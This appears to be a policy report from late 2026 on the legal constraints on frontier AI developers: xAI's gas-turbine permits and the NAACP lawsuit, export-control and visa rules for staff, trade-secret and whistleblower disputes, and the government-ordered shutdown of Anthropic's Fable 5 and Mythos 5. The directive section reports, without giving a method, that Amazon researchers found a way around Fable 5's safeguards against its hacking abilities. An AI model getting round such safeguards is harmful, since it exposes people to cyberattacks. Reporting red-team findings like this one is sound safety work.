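Colossus 2 has plenty of chips. Its legal problems are about electricity, and they began at an earlier site. In June 2024 xAI announced the data centre now called Colossus 1, also in Memphis, and started installing gas turbines there without air permits. The local utility could supply only 50 megawatts at first, and the regional power authority approved another 150 in November, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous online guide to the permits and lawsuits. By April 2025 the site had 35 turbines that could generate about 420 megawatts.

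The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) photographed the turbines from the air. On 17 June 2025, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, it gave xAI the 60 days' notice that the Clean Air Act requires before a private group can sue. Two weeks later the county health department approved 15 turbines, and xAI eventually removed the others. SELC's timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, places the removal after the notice. It is an inference that the notice prompted the removal, because the permit and the new grid supply had also reduced xAI's need for the extra turbines. In December a local board dismissed an appeal over the turbines as moot.

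By then xAI was generating power in another state. In July 2025 its subsidiary MZX Tech had bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the border from Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that turbines on trailers counted as "mobile sources" and needed no air permit if they stayed 12 months or less. The first arrived within days, and there were 27 by early January 2026.

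That month the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued new standards for turbines, including temporary ones. SELC read them as confirming that xAI needed permits. A spokesperson for the Mississippi regulator disagreed, according to News From The States' *State to hold permit hearing for xAI turbines in Southaven*. In March the state approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines at the site. SELC (2026) says officials later admitted they had based the permit's timetable on xAI's schedule.

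The NAACP sued on 14 April 2026, and on 6 May it asked for a preliminary injunction to shut down the unpermitted turbines. xAI kept adding turbines. The inventory attached to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists 69, of which 32 arrived after the NAACP sued. Those 32 could supply about 900 megawatts, and all 69 about 1,700.

#### The July 2026 order

MZX Tech and the state signed that order on 30 July. The company agreed to add no more temporary turbines after 15 July, to test emissions, and to retire each unit on a fixed date, the last in July 2027. In return, the state let 13 turbines run past the 12-month limit and agreed that the company had not broken Mississippi's permit rules. Some of the 13 got up to five extra months (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*).

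xAI agreed to the retirement dates and the ban on adding turbines, but these terms burden it little. Most of the turbines already had to leave within a year, and the last two arrived on the day the ban began. Eleven turbines, with about 270 megawatts of output, were due to stop in August, and xAI told an appeals court in October that it had removed nearly a dozen. The first 27 turbines, which prompted the lawsuit, must all stop by the end of 2026, while the other 42 can run into 2027.

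Residents also sued over the turbines' noise. In July the company said it was spending millions of dollars on sound walls and silencers, but it described this as an effort to be a good neighbour, so any link to the lawsuit is an inference.

#### The federal lawsuit

The US Justice Department took xAI's side in June, citing the military's use of xAI's chatbot, Grok. It claimed the power to end the NAACP's case. Judge Debra Brown rejected that claim on 19 October, though she allowed the government to take part, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). (Earthjustice, an environmental law group, also represents the NAACP.)

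On 30 October Brown refused to dismiss the lawsuit. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources and that Mississippi's contrary view does not bind the court, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The ruling removes xAI's main defence but does not establish that the company broke the law. Earthjustice's page on the case, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, showed no decision on the injunction by late November.

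An injunction would matter far more to xAI than a fine. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation lasting a year. If the judge counted each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation, the penalty for a year could reach $1.2 billion, though courts often award less than the maximum. xAI told the appeals court that with an injunction Grok "would effectively cease to function" and the company would lose billions of dollars, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). xAI also said that the Southaven facilities support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. xAI has a strong reason to emphasise the damage because it is trying to avoid an injunction, but a sudden loss of power could clearly affect developers that are not defendants.

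### Waiting for the grid or building generation first

xAI used three sources of power, and something different limited each of them:

| Source | Power | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis grid | 50 MW, then approval for another 150 MW | First supply about two months after the announcement; approval for the rest in five | Capacity of the local grid |
| Temporary turbines in Southaven | About 500 MW by January 2026 and 1,700 MW by July | First units within days of the state's letter | The 12-month limit and the NAACP's lawsuit |
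| Permanent plant in Southaven | 1,200 MW | About seven months for the permit; still under construction in July 2026 | Supply-chain delays |

By building generation first, xAI got its chips running much sooner than if it had waited for the grid. The wait can be longer elsewhere. In northern Virginia, the largest data-centre market, the utility Dominion warned in 2024 that the biggest new connections could take up to seven years. But a developer that builds generation first may spend billions on chips whose power a judge can later cut off.

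The permanent plant shows why legal delays should be separated from shortages. The state took about seven months to issue the permit, and the company then needed the old turbines for longer because some of the new ones were late. Issuing the permit faster might have done little except lengthen the wait for equipment.

### Local moratoria

A local government can stop a data centre before it needs power by refusing to rezone the land or by adopting a moratorium, a temporary ban on new approvals. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, after the developer had withdrawn the project that alarmed residents. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

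Heatmap Pro, a research service, counted at least 25 US data-centre projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used 4.7 gigawatts. Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. These totals are poor measures of what moratoria do, because they include zoning refusals, lawsuits and voluntary withdrawals, and some of the projects might have failed anyway for lack of power, customers or money.

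A moratorium can also move construction elsewhere without reducing it. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and developers built many in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor instead. A local ban probably delays a frontier developer more than it limits its total compute, because the developer can often choose among several sites. Most cancelled projects therefore count as inferred responses.

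### What the compute is used for

By early December 2026 no US court or agency had publicly limited the size of a frontier developer's training run, or ordered a developer to spend compute on safety research. The nonprofits' suit to halt frontier development was still pending, and OpenAI's training pauses that year were its own decisions. California's threshold of 10^26 operations determines which developers have to publish safety information, but doesn't limit the size of the models they train. Chip controls, which restrict Chinese developers' hardware, come closest to a legal limit on training. An injunction over air pollution in Mississippi could also interrupt a training run.

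The best-known commitment on how to use compute was voluntary. In July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* announced an OpenAI team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date to this problem over the next four years. The pledge did not include compute secured later, so if OpenAI's supply grew tenfold, it would cover only 2% of the new total.

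Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not release figures showing how much compute the team had received.

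State attorneys general now cite the pledge in their cases against OpenAI as an example of a broken safety promise. This fits the consumer-protection theory behind their suits, but OpenAI has plausible answers. The pledge's four-year period does not end until July 2027, and probably few people chose ChatGPT because of a research budget. Even if the states win on this point, a court is more likely to penalize OpenAI for the statement than to order it to reserve chips for safety research.

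## Hiring, staff access and departures

Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, and many of those in the United States came from abroad. The research group MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures include researchers at universities, and they overstate how many people visa and export rules can affect, because some have since become permanent residents or citizens.

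### When showing someone a model counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, written for staff of a US national laboratory, lists reading plans, conversation and hands-on training as forms of release. A company may therefore need the same licence to let a Chinese engineer read controlled code in San Francisco as it would to send that code to a company in Beijing.

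According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*, the rule exempts naturalised US citizens and permanent residents. It also exempts refugees and people granted asylum. Someone who moved from China to Canada and became a citizen there normally counts as Canadian. Published information is exempt too, so a developer that lets anyone download a model's weights (the numbers set during training) need not withhold them from its own staff.

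Most work on language models has not required such licences. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the unpublished weights of the largest models, but it exempted permanent regular employees of American companies and those from certain allied countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic covered the company's foreign employees, but two weeks later the department exempted them for one of the two models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The directive also treated remote access to a model as an export, unlike the department's earlier guidance on cloud software. On that reading, a developer would need licences even for foreign staff who only prompt the model.

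Upadhyay (2026), in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, sets out what an employer should do about controlled technology. For an AI model, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Decide what is controlled. It could be the weights, the training code, technical documents or any use of the model.
2. Check the citizenship and residency of everyone with access, including contractors.
3. Block access for anyone who may need a licence.
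4. Apply for the licences, and restore access only when they arrive.

The third step is the hardest, because employees often reach a model through coding tools or automated agents without selecting it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to look for these indirect routes and record when they closed each one. Separating access can also split a research team whose members review each other's code. A developer that cannot separate people quickly can only switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did.

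Upadhyay puts civil fines for breaking export controls at about $374,000 or more per violation, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. But the largest penalties Upadhyay cites involve companies such as Boeing and the disk-drive maker Seagate, not AI developers. An employer must also state in each H-1B visa petition whether the worker needs an export licence.

An employer that is too cautious can also break federal law, which restricts hiring discrimination based on citizenship status. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, now xAI's parent, for allegedly turning away refugees and people granted asylum on the mistaken ground that export law barred it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in February 2025.

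### The $100,000 visa fee

The H-1B is the main US visa for skilled foreign workers. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for many new H-1B visas, which had cost them $2,000 to $5,000. The order exempted renewals and people already in the country on student visas, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). The student exemption spared AI developers the fee for much of their hiring from American universities.

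Twenty states sued over the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, and on 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for them and voided it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). He held that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised, and an appeals court refused on 24 July to suspend his ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). A California judge also struck down the policies for carrying out Trump's order because the agencies had skipped required procedures (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). Another judge had rejected a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group.

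Trump extended the order in September 2026 to 21 September 2027, while appeals in the states' and the Chamber's cases were still undecided, according to *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The extension did not lift Sorokin's block on collecting the fee.

The Department of Homeland Security's proposed regulation, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual visa limit, including those for people with advanced American degrees. It could matter more to AI developers than Trump's order because it would reach many of the graduates whom the order exempted. The department describes the fee as a way to recover the cost of running the immigration system, perhaps to avoid the objection that it is a tax.

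A leading developer could afford either fee. Paying $100,000 for each of 100 hires would cost $10 million, less than Meta reportedly offered some individual researchers in 2025. A start-up would find it much harder to pay. Some researchers can also use the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, to which neither fee applies.

There is little evidence of how the fee has affected frontier developers. Reuters links the expansion in India of Alphabet, Google's parent, to changes in how the government screens and processes visa applicants, but Alphabet has other reasons to grow there, so the link is an inference. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* cites a 92% fall in H-1B registrations by large IT outsourcing firms. Those firms do a different kind of hiring from frontier developers, and the fall may partly reflect the government's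 change to the visa lottery to favour better-paid workers.

### What employees may take to a rival

California does not enforce most non-compete agreements, so a researcher there can usually leave one developer and join another immediately. Companies in the state rely mainly on trade-secret law, which protects confidential information such as source code but lets employees use their general skills elsewhere. In Britain, Google DeepMind has more control over moves to competitors, and some of its staff there had paid non-competes of up to a year, *Business Insider* reported in April 2025.

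The main trade-secret dispute between frontier developers began in August 2025, when xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential files about Grok and accepted a job at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. In September xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI was hiring xAI's employees to obtain xAI's secrets.

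Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI file a new version, which she dismissed on 15 June. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, according to *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (The Straits Times, 2026). It also had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* (Law360). The second dismissal was with prejudice (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*), so xAI can appeal but cannot file the same claims again.

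The ruling makes it harder for a company to sue a rival just for hiring several of its employees. A plaintiff needs facts that connect the new employer to the theft, such as a recruiter asking for files. Employers can protect themselves with little effort by telling recruits in writing to bring nothing from their old employer. The order restricting Li applied to one person, and the lawsuit did not force OpenAI to change how it hires.

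The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security by limiting which employees could discuss sensitive projects, adding fingerprint checks and keeping some technology on offline systems. The company had sped up this work after DeepSeek released a competing model in January. xAI's lawsuit did not prompt these changes, because it was not filed until September.

Employees who take secrets can also face criminal charges. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Each count of economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, which probably deters an individual more than a civil suit between two companies does.

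### What former employees may say

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares in the company's profits that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

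The chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat. Piper then published company documents containing such terms, some with Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and said it would remove the clause from its exit papers.

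Publicity and employee anger are the most likely causes of this change. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators, but the complaint became public in July, after OpenAI had dropped the terms. That same month, Anthropic said it had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements and would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Anthropic was under much less pressure than OpenAI, which suggests that companies respond to each other's scandals.

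California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

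The California protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to notice a problem may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. It protects reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not disclosures to journalists, so Piper's sources would have gained little from it. Since August 2026, European Union whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

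### Hiring a team without buying its company

A developer that wants a start-up's researchers can hire them directly and pay the start-up for a licence to its technology. The start-up uses the money to repay its investors and continues to exist with fewer staff. In the United States, companies usually have to notify the antitrust agencies before a large acquisition of shares or assets, but usually not before making job offers or taking a non-exclusive licence, so the deal can close before an agency looks at it.

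| Deal | Reported payment | Known response from competition authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection (March 2024) | About $650 million | The UK authority reviewed and cleared it; the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry |
| Amazon and Adept (June 2024) | About $330 million | The FTC asked for information |
| Google and Character.AI (August 2024) | About $2.7 billion | The US Justice Department examined it |
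| Google and Windsurf (July 2025) | About $2.4 billion | None known |

The British decision on Inflection is the most useful precedent. The Competition and Markets Authority held in September 2024 that a team and its know-how can amount to a business, so hiring them can count as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger but lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did little business in Germany.

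No authority is known to have undone one of these deals. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency would examine them, which may make lawyers more cautious. So far antitrust law has probably changed the form of the deals more than their number. This is an inference, because buyers could also prefer this structure for letting them choose whom they hire and leave the start-up's debts and lawsuits behind.

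### Legal staff and resignations

No frontier developer publishes how many hours its employees spend on lawsuits and investigations, so the available evidence is anecdotal. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who had already left, reportedly testified for nearly ten hours in a single session in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Lawsuits probably take more of senior researchers' time than the hours they spend testifying, since they also have to search for documents and prepare with lawyers.

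The figures for policy staff are slightly better. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2024 that OpenAI's global affairs team had grown from three people at the start of 2023 to 35. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. But the whole company was growing fast, and policy staff mostly try to influence laws, so these figures are a poor measure of the work that goes into complying with laws.

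Few employees have publicly said they left because of a legal or political dispute. Some resigned over military contracts. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China accounted for about 40% of the decision to leave. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that after the June 2026 directive, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would go home. No published count shows that they did.

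*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The following month, *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

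## Releasing a model under United States government review

No federal law requires an AI developer to get permission before releasing a model. But in June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to restrict two models three days after their launch, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of such models.

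### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The government was already testing some models under agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes those that the Commerce Department announced in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

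The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design the new review. Their first task was a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which the NSA's director would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer could also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

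The order's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If those partners then had the model for two weeks before everyone else, the public launch would come up to 44 days after the developer gave the model to the government. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May had allowed the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

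The order does not authorise mandatory licences for new models, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) saw significant official machinery behind the formally voluntary scheme. This limit on licensing applies only to the order's section on model releases, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### How Anthropic's models went offline

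Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 was its strongest model for finding software flaws, and the company intended it for selected partners. Fable 5 was a version for the general public, with safeguards meant to block access to Mythos's hacking abilities.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone that evening. Kahn had published a news story about it by 12:25 am.

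The ban on foreigners became a general shutdown because Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign. An online service can estimate where a user is, but that does not distinguish an American in Chicago from a Canadian who lives next door. At the civil fine mentioned earlier, about $374,000 per violation, a thousand mistakes could cost $374 million. Blocking foreign users was an ordered change, while cutting off Americans was, strictly speaking, a stated response, although Anthropic had little practical choice.

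A US official confirmed on Saturday that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *Fortune* (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the letter.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg and reported by *Fortune* (2026). The partners were more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, returned before the one with stronger safeguards, probably because officials could check a short list of customers.

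Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, starting with the platforms it controls, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* reports that subscribers' plans included the model only until 7 July, after which they had to pay for what they used.

#### What Anthropic agreed to

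Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that he was lifting the ban on Fable 5 after the company agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" associated with it. The *Financial Times* reported the letter, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) summarised that report. TweakTown reports that Anthropic also agreed to cooperate on government access and evaluation.

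Anthropic agreed to these changes, but much of what it promised may not have been new. It had already let the US government test Fable's safeguards before the launch. It was also monitoring for misuse and had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

### The legal basis and what was new

The government did not publish the letter or name the law behind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the letter most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

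The department usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter, but it can also send a single company an is-informed letter. It has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Nvidia learned from one that it needed a licence for the H20. The letters often come before a public rule.

Is-informed letters normally concern particular customers or countries. This one covered all foreigners worldwide and applied to models that had not been under export controls. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, as the previous section explained.

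According to Just Security, the power to send these letters covers activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. A model that finds software flaws does not obviously fall under that power. Commerce could argue that someone might use the model in a weapons programme, but that is true of many general-purpose tools. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no judge had to decide whether the argument was sufficient.

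### Was the directive justified?

The government's reasons are known mainly from press reports and from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes their report of this as the trigger for the directive. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, the report made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos.

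Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's teams and outside testers, including the US government, had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a method that broadly defeated them. Anthropic also argued that nobody can yet make such safeguards perfect, so a government that recalled models for narrow failures would stop every developer from releasing new models.

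Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those other public models already posed. Stamos told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

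There is also a reasonable argument for the government's action. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, and then released a product in which only safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. A government that took this warning seriously would want to act when the safeguards failed, and it may have had classified evidence that Stamos did not see. The security researcher Peter Girnus told Kahn's readers, in effect, that Anthropic had made the government's case for it by describing its own product as a munition.

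Even so, the remedy was a poor match for the problem. The letter left Americans free to use both models, so an American criminal could still use the bypass. It also barred hospitals and banks in allied countries from using the models to find flaws in their own systems. The government could have asked Anthropic to fix the bypass, or to restrict Fable's security features while it did.

Some observers suspected retaliation, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The evidence for retaliation is mixed. The government had singled out Anthropic even though other public models could reportedly do the same things, but within two weeks it was also restricting OpenAI, with which it had better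 relations.

### How OpenAI limited GPT-5.6

On Wednesday 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials approving access "customer by customer". The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

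OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol that Friday to about 20 approved customers, which it did not name. It said publicly that it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default and that it expected broader availability "in the coming weeks".

OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request, so this is a stated response. But the request may not have been the only reason. OpenAI believed the model was below its own threshold for serious cyber risk, but it also cited uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools as a reason for a phased release. Without the request, it might still have started with a small group, but it is much less likely that it would have let officials choose the customers.

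OpenAI's customers lost less than Anthropic's, because a late launch disappoints people who were waiting, while withdrawing a model can break products that customers have already built. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) called the Fable shutdown unprecedented and deeply jarring for developers.

### Is the process settled?

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, just after the 60-day deadline. Officials presented it on 4 August to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but had no plan to publish it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

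*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the best account of the framework's contents, drawing on people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models (whose weights the developer does not publish) that are state of the art and present national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Developers submit a nearly finished model, and officials from several agencies have up to 30 days to review it.

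Under one reported term, the model stays in a high-security environment during the review, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it. Developers often use a new model to write code and help with research before they release it, so a 30-day restriction could slow work on the next model and delay sales of this one.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Their developers avoid a delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that the public cannot rely on rules that only the companies have seen.

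The White House has since added two more arrangements. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one of them, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in which they promise independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. As the title suggests, a company that breaks the commitment faces no legal penalty under it.

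In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It told developers to report incidents and began 120 days of work that will run into early 2027 (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

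Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, with no reported repeat of the June restrictions. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials had either model for 30 days before its release. The few companies that know the rules can predict the process better than they could in June, but the administration can change the framework without notice and Commerce can still send another letter.

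### What the shutdown cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was roughly $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. At that rate, it could have lost at most about $2.3 billion in sales during the 18 days the controls were in force.

The actual loss was probably far smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could switch, and subscribers had often already paid. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses had had time to depend on them. If a tenth of Anthropic's revenue had been at risk, the loss would have been $230 million. Figures in *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) show revenue growing about 144% in the quarter of the shutdown, so any loss was small compared with the growth.

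The ceiling does not include later effects, such as customers who moved to a rival for good or investors who became more cautious. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated some of these effects. After the government lifted the controls, FutureSearch raised its pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its middle forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. Its middle forecast for Anthropic's stock market listing moved from December to November. These figures come from one forecaster's model, but they suggest that the main effect of the controls was to make a bad outcome more likely.

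### A developer's choices

Early testing is the least burdensome precaution, but it doesn't rule out a later restriction. The US government helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable before launch and restricted the model anyway. Testers may have no authority over the officials who can issue an order, and new evidence can appear after launch. Testing still helps a developer find weaknesses in time to fix them. A company should keep a record of what it showed officials and how they replied. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises developers to review their past dealings with the government before the new Congress begins asking questions.

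Releasing a model in stages limits the damage if the government later objects. A company that starts with a hundred business customers can check who they are and will disrupt fewer people if it has to stop. It gives up some revenue, and rivals may catch up in the meantime. The company should try to keep control over who gets access, because a government that approves each customer can also favour some of them.

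Preparing to separate users by nationality would also help. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need such controls. Checking identity documents for hundreds of millions of consumers would be expensive and intrusive, but a developer could do it for large business accounts. If Anthropic had been able to do so on 12 June, it might have kept some American customers online.

A company can legally refuse a government request, but not an export-control order. OpenAI had no legal duty to limit GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to, but the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost two models to an order. Anthropic's example probably made the request more persuasive.

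A lawsuit in June would probably have been too slow. A judge might have taken weeks to rule, and Anthropic had its models back in 18 days. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge agencies. Anthropic could still have argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is much less clear whether that protection extends to running a model for foreign customers. A lawsuit makes more sense against a restriction that looks permanent, or for a company that wants a precedent in place before Commerce sends another letter.

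### What Congress might put in its place

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set by statute. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October and The Next Web describes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

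| Proposal | Power to stop a release | Other main terms | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Government could block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards | Remain in force |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Advanced models would need approval before release | Commerce regulator and evaluations, as in the other two bills | Remain in force |
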